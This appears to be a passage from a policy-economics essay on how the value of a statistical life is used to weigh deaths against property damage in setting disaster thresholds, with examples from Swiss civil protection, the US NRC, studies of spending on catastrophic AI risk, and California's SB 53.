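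Another agency, the Federal Office for Spatial Development, maintains the VSL used to price a death. Horizons' *The equation of costs, risk and life* (2025) explains that this agency adapts OECD figures to changes in Swiss GDP and prices. One of its project managers gives the example of rebuilding a roundabout, at CHF 700 per person, to cut the annual risk of a fatal accident by 0.01%. That is CHF 7 million per expected death prevented (700 ÷ 0.0001). At the official VSL of CHF 7.4 million, the reduction is worth CHF 740 per person, slightly more than it costs, so the work is worth doing.

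The civil protection office then uses the same boundaries in francs for every indicator, the first at CHF 50 million and the second at CHF 150 million. At CHF 5 million per death, those sums correspond to the office's boundaries of 10 and 30 deaths. At CHF 500,000 per life-threatening injury, they correspond to its boundaries of 100 and 300 injuries. Unlike the UK scale, the Swiss scale has the same ratio of francs to deaths at each boundary, because officials derived the number of deaths from the money.

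The office's scale uses CHF 5 million per death, although the official VSL has risen from CHF 6.2 million in 2016 to CHF 7.4 million. Using the full new figure would have moved the first boundary from 10 deaths to about seven, and scenarios from earlier editions would no longer have been comparable. The office therefore kept CHF 5 million for sorting deaths into classes and adds the other CHF 2.4 million directly to a scenario's total cost, to reflect lost work and consumer spending. Each death thus adds the full VSL to the total, even though the ratio between the limits is only 68% of it.

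Adding the harms together also captures the mixed incidents that California's definition misses. In the Swiss analysis, a scenario with 40 deaths and CHF 900 million of damage comes to about CHF 1.2 billion (40 × 7.4 million + 900 million), and neither harm has to reach its own threshold to count.

The Federal Office for Civil Protection went further in KATARISK, a study it published in 2003. It priced harms by people's willingness to pay to prevent them, then multiplied the total by a factor for the size of the event, from 1 for the smallest class to 100 for the largest. This factor reflects very strong catastrophe aversion, but because it applied to the total, the amount of damage counted as equal to one death stayed the same within each class.

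### Telling a price from a coincidence

The Swiss ratio is 0.7 times the official VSL. Seveso III's ratio for damage inside a plant is 0.6 times the VSL, Swiss Re's is 0.5 times and the UK's at level 3 is 1.2 times, but nothing from those three bodies suggests that they priced a life. A ratio near the VSL is therefore poor evidence that someone used the VSL to set it, and California's ratio of 1.4 times is poor evidence of whether California did.

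The Swiss scale also differs from the rest in that its price per death has a stated basis and its ratio of damage to deaths stays the same as disasters get bigger. By contrast, the committee analyses of California's SB 53 don't mention a price per death, and the ratio in its thresholds doubled during drafting.

These four bodies are a small sample, chosen because they publish both a casualty threshold and a damage threshold, so it could have missed a more secretive agency that puts a monetary value on lives. They also use their thresholds for different purposes. Still, the one body that put a monetary value on lives had a practical reason to, since it had to combine deaths and property damage into a single total. Seveso III and Swiss Re's record don't require such a total, and neither does a law under which meeting either threshold is enough.

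## What can the value of a statistical life properly tell us about AI disasters?

The VSL can help a government decide how much to spend on making a disaster less likely. Every safety rule costs something, so an official who adopts one rule and rejects another has decided, at least roughly, what a lower risk of death is worth. Stating that value as a price lets other people check the decision. But the price is only useful alongside the chance of the disaster, how much a rule would lower that chance, and what the rule would cost, and the AI thresholds contain none of these.

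### Pricing a rule

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that kills 50 people and does $1 billion of damage, and a proposed rule would remove that chance completely. The benefits each year are:

deaths: 1/100 × 50 × $14.2 million = $7.1 million

damage: 1/100 × $1 billion = $10 million

Together they come to $17.1 million, which an analyst would compare with the rule's cost. The rule is worth having if it costs $12 million a year, but if it costs $25 million, the money would do more good elsewhere. A rule that only halved the chance of an attack would be worth $8.55 million, so it would not justify either cost.

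The choice of VSL has a limited effect here because damage accounts for more than half of the benefit. The total benefit is $13.3 million with the Department of Health and Human Services' low value and $20.75 million with its high value. With the British figure it is $11.3 million, so the $12 million rule would narrowly fail a cost-benefit test.

This calculation does not use California's thresholds. When legislators cut the casualty number from 100 to 50, the threshold ratio doubled, but the rule in the example would still have been worth $17.1 million. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the rule would be worth $1.71 million, but the ratio would still be $20 million.

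Nobody knows the chance of such an attack, but an analyst can calculate how much a rule must lower it to justify the rule's cost, as the Department of Homeland Security does for terrorism rules. A $12 million rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by $12 million ÷ $1.71 billion, or about 1 in 140. Officials then only have to judge whether the rule would lower the chance by more than that. This is still hard for a disclosure law like SB 53, because its effect on safety depends on what companies and officials do with the information.

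### Radiation doses and reactor accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has to weigh deaths and property damage in rare accidents. It measures a population's exposure to radiation in person-rem, the sum of everyone's individual doses in rem, a standard unit of dose. The current guidance, NRC's *Regulatory Analysis*, values each person-rem at $7,300 in 2025 dollars:

$12.6 million × 5.8/10,000 ≈ $7,300

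The first number is the NRC's VSL, and the second is the added chance of a fatal cancer from one rem. If an accident gave 100,000 people one rem each, it would cause about 58 deaths on average, valued at $730 million. A safety improvement that lowered the yearly chance of this accident by 1 in 10,000 would have a health benefit worth $73,000 a year.

In a 2022 report on the method, NRC staff limit the use of this price to small changes in risk across a population. They reject using it for "any single individual's life" and exclude any dose that could kill someone soon after exposure. They also say the agency would typically rely more on other considerations when costs and benefits are close, for example within a factor of five.

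From 1985, the NRC used a single rate of $1,000 per person-rem to cover all losses outside the plant, including deaths and property damage. That could work only if damage rose in proportion to radiation dose. But an accident that contaminated an empty industrial district could destroy a great deal of property while exposing hardly anyone. In 1995 the NRC raised the rate to $2,000, limited it to health effects and began requiring separate estimates of property damage.

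A figure can also stay in a regulation for decades. The Commission adopted the $1,000 figure as an interim measure in 1975, when published estimates ranged from $10 to $980, and it still applied to the design of reactors' radioactive waste systems in 2022. The American Institute of Physics reports that a rule the NRC proposed in 2026 gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit on the cost of extra protection. That amount is in 2014 dollars, and the NRC has since raised it by 40% in its guidance.

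After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC staff considered requiring filters on the emergency vents of some US reactors. The filters would trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure after the core had melted. In NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* (2012), the staff valued health effects and property damage separately, then added them. Their best estimate of the benefits they could price was $42 million to $87 million, against a cost of $520 million to $670 million.

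A higher VSL would not have closed that gap, because most of the benefit came from avoiding property damage. Even if half of the $87 million had come from health benefits, replacing the $2,000 per person-rem used at the time with today's $7,300 would have raised the total to only about $200 million.

The staff recommended the filters anyway, giving a high value to benefits they couldn't price, such as an additional barrier against a release and more effective emergency planning. Beyond Nuclear (2014), an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports that most of the commissioners rejected the recommendation in March 2013. The calculation didn't settle the argument, but it showed that a supporter of the filters had to believe the unpriced benefits were worth at least $430 million.

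An AI regulator could copy this method, but its probability estimates would be much weaker. Reactor engineers have spent decades estimating how often pumps and valves fail, and no comparable record exists for AI disasters.

### Preventing global catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the VSL to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Combined and spread evenly over time, these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, which is under nine billion, so each American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%.

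They then propose a programme that includes early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The benefit is:

expected deaths prevented: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

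value: 181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million was the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Dividing by 1.07^10 discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

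This is a fair use of the VSL, even though the disaster is enormous, because each person's risk falls by only 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade and the programme costs about $1,200 per American. This use avoids the problem Martin and Pindyck met, where adding up values for a whole population gave a sum that no country could pay.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is much harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they think the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion and the programme would fail the test.

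They also test the programme as a package, with itemised costs of about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a much easier standard to meet than the package's, so the case for the AI spending is stronger.

A critic could object that there are cheaper ways to save lives. The programme costs about $2.2 million for each expected American death it prevents, or $4.3 million after accounting for the delay. Both figures are well below the VSL, but US health researchers often judge treatments against a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley find that the programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, it would be worth half as much, which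 is less than it costs.

They reply that the $50,000 limit has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation, and that many parts of the programme would meet it anyway. The whole programme would pass with a reduction of 0.5 points. Still, the objection is right about a limit of cost-benefit analysis. A programme that passes is better than not spending the money, but spending the same sum on something else might save more lives.

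Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think a policy based on the loss of all future people would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. Instead, they would count what people alive today are willing to pay to benefit later generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help humanity recover from a catastrophe.

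Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents future lives will find this far too low. The VSL can't settle that disagreement, because it measures what people would pay for their own safety, which leaves out people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley argue that their policy would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that gave future people great weight, since the most effective measures would pass either policy's test. That is plausible while governments spend so little, but they offer it as a judgement, without a calculation.

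### Spending to reduce existential risk from AI

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by calculating that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). This would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years if the money removed the whole risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19, when lost economic activity cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP and the risk of death was about 0.3%.

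Since money probably can't remove all of the risk, he builds a model in which a person divides their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. They choose x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

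δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

In Jones's main case, the starting risk (δ₀) is 1% over ten years, and the share of it that money can remove (φ) is half. The effectiveness of spending (α) is set so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if they care nothing for future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is zero in a third of them.

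The 15.8% figure doesn't fit Jones's assumptions. Halving a 1% risk is worth at most $50,000 per person at $10 million per life, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The January 2025 draft seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost.

If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount in the main case is zero. However, a starting risk of 5%, the lower of the medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. Future people also make a large difference. If the risk is 1% but people care about one future generation the size of today's population, they should spend nearly 3% a year. (Jones's own figure for that case is 29.5%.)

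Jones uses a similar price for a life to Shulman and Thornley, but they disagree greatly about what safety spending can achieve. In Jones's main case, spending Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. That is a twentieth of the reduction in global catastrophe risk that Shulman and Thornley expect. In the same case, spending a full year's GDP would prevent deaths at a cost of about $34 million each, so a road programme at $14 million per death would be a better buy. More research on the VSL would do little to resolve the disagreement about what spending can achieve.

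Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises the same difficulty in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari points out that the deaths and costs in the pandemic were fairly clear, while it is much less clear what AI safety money would buy. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so the money spent is only part of what society would give up. The wording of survey questions may bias estimates of the risk. Governments will also learn more about the danger over time.

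Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. This objection challenges the use of the VSL itself, but it does not apply to a disaster with 50 deaths, which would leave humanity's future intact. The VSL is therefore easier to justify for disasters near California's thresholds than for the ones these economists and philosophers study, although the probabilities are just as uncertain.

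### What the threshold ratio can reveal

The VSL also has a modest use in checking the thresholds themselves. Suppose every casualty is a death, and price the deaths in an incident using the VSL. If the incident gets worse while the mix of deaths and damage stays the same, it reaches the casualty limit before the damage limit when:

deaths as a share of total harm > VSL / (VSL + threshold ratio)

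The table applies this to a limit of 50 deaths paired with different damage limits.

| Damage limit | Threshold ratio | Multiple of $14.2 million | Casualty limit comes first if deaths are more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200,000 | 0.01 | 99% of the harm |
| $500 million | $10 million | 0.7 | 59% of the harm |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 | 42% of the harm |
| $2 billion | $40 million | 2.8 | 26% of the harm |
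| $50 billion | $1 billion | 70 | 1.4% of the harm |

If the damage threshold were $10 million, the casualty threshold would hardly ever matter, because almost any deadly incident would also do that much damage. If it were $50 billion, the damage threshold would matter only in incidents that killed very few people relative to the damage they did. Legislators might have a good reason to pair either figure with the casualty threshold, but they should be able to give it. At California's $1 billion, an incident could easily reach either threshold first, and the same would be true at $2 billion.

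The scheme that pairs 100 deaths with damage of 1% of gross national product is a real example of an extreme ratio. In an economy the size of the United States, that 1% is about $300 billion, which makes the ratio more than 200 times the VSL. A disaster there would nearly always cause 100 deaths before it caused that much damage. The check doesn't help with OpenAI's thresholds, because they are so vague that the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 32 times the VSL.

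We can't conclude anything from a ratio within a factor of two or three of the VSL, because the Department of Health and Human Services' own high value is more than three times its low value. Even a legislature that accepted $14.2 million per death could have good reason to choose a different ratio.

Suppose a legislature values each death at $14.2 million. Suppose also that applying a law's duties to one type of incident costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of that incident by 1 in 1,000. The duties are worth their cost only if the incident would do more than $1 billion of harm, which means about 70 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If the duties work somewhat better against deadly incidents, and lower their chance by 1.4 in 1,000, the threshold for deaths falls to about 50 while the threshold for damage stays at $1 billion. These are California's thresholds, so a legislature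 could set them while valuing every death at $14.2 million.

### Other ways to weigh deaths against losses

Some economists would replace the VSL with a social welfare function, which adds up people's wellbeing instead of what they would pay. A utilitarian function counts equal gains in wellbeing equally, while a prioritarian one gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2014) shows that these functions can rank safety measures differently from the VSL.

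Take two people whose utility is the square root of their wealth, one with $7.1 million and the other with $710,000. If a measure lowers both people's risk of death by the same small amount, the VSL makes the richer person's reduction worth ten times as much. A utilitarian function makes it worth 3.2 times as much, because the richer person's utility is 3.2 times as high. A prioritarian function can value the two reductions equally or favour the poorer person, depending on how much extra weight it gives to the worse off.

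US agencies avoid part of this problem by using one VSL for everybody, but they still count each dollar of damage equally. Losing a dollar is 3.2 times as bad for the poorer person in the example as for the richer one. A utilitarian who set the damage limit at $1 billion for losses among people like the richer one would set it at about $316 million for losses among people like the poorer one. A reporting rule with limits like these would be hard to apply, because officials would have to find out whose property an incident had destroyed before they knew whether the incident counted.

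Switching to a social welfare function wouldn't necessarily give extra weight to deaths that happen together. The standard versions have no such catastrophe aversion, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the work of Adler and colleagues. Adding it requires choosing a particular function that judges outcomes after the event.

Another option is to count years of life lost. If 50 people with an average of 40 years left die, they lose 2,000 years in total. The deaths of 34 children with 60 years left each would exceed a limit of 2,000 years, but it would take 201 deaths among people with ten years left each. Counting years would also make it easier to give injuries less weight than deaths. But this limit would give older people's lives a lower value, and the public protested when the EPA did that.

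Pricing those years reintroduces much of the uncertainty in the VSL. The NRC report notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has valued a year of life at between $100,000 and $532,000. At those values, 2,000 years are worth between $200 million and $1.06 billion. The White House budget office has warned that dividing a VSL by the years a person has left gives no independent evidence of what a year is worth.

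Legislators could instead set limits for deaths and dollars separately, without converting one into the other. California's "or" test already works this way, so the thresholds could stay as they are, each with its own justification. Legislators could also add a third test to cover some mixed incidents, such as more than 25 casualties and more than $500 million of damage. This would cover the incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage, but not one with 20 deaths and $950 million.

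Separate scales help much less when officials have to choose between safety rules. They might have the budget for only one of two equally expensive rules, one that would prevent five deaths and another that would prevent $60 million of damage. Choosing the first implies that preventing a death is worth at least $12 million.
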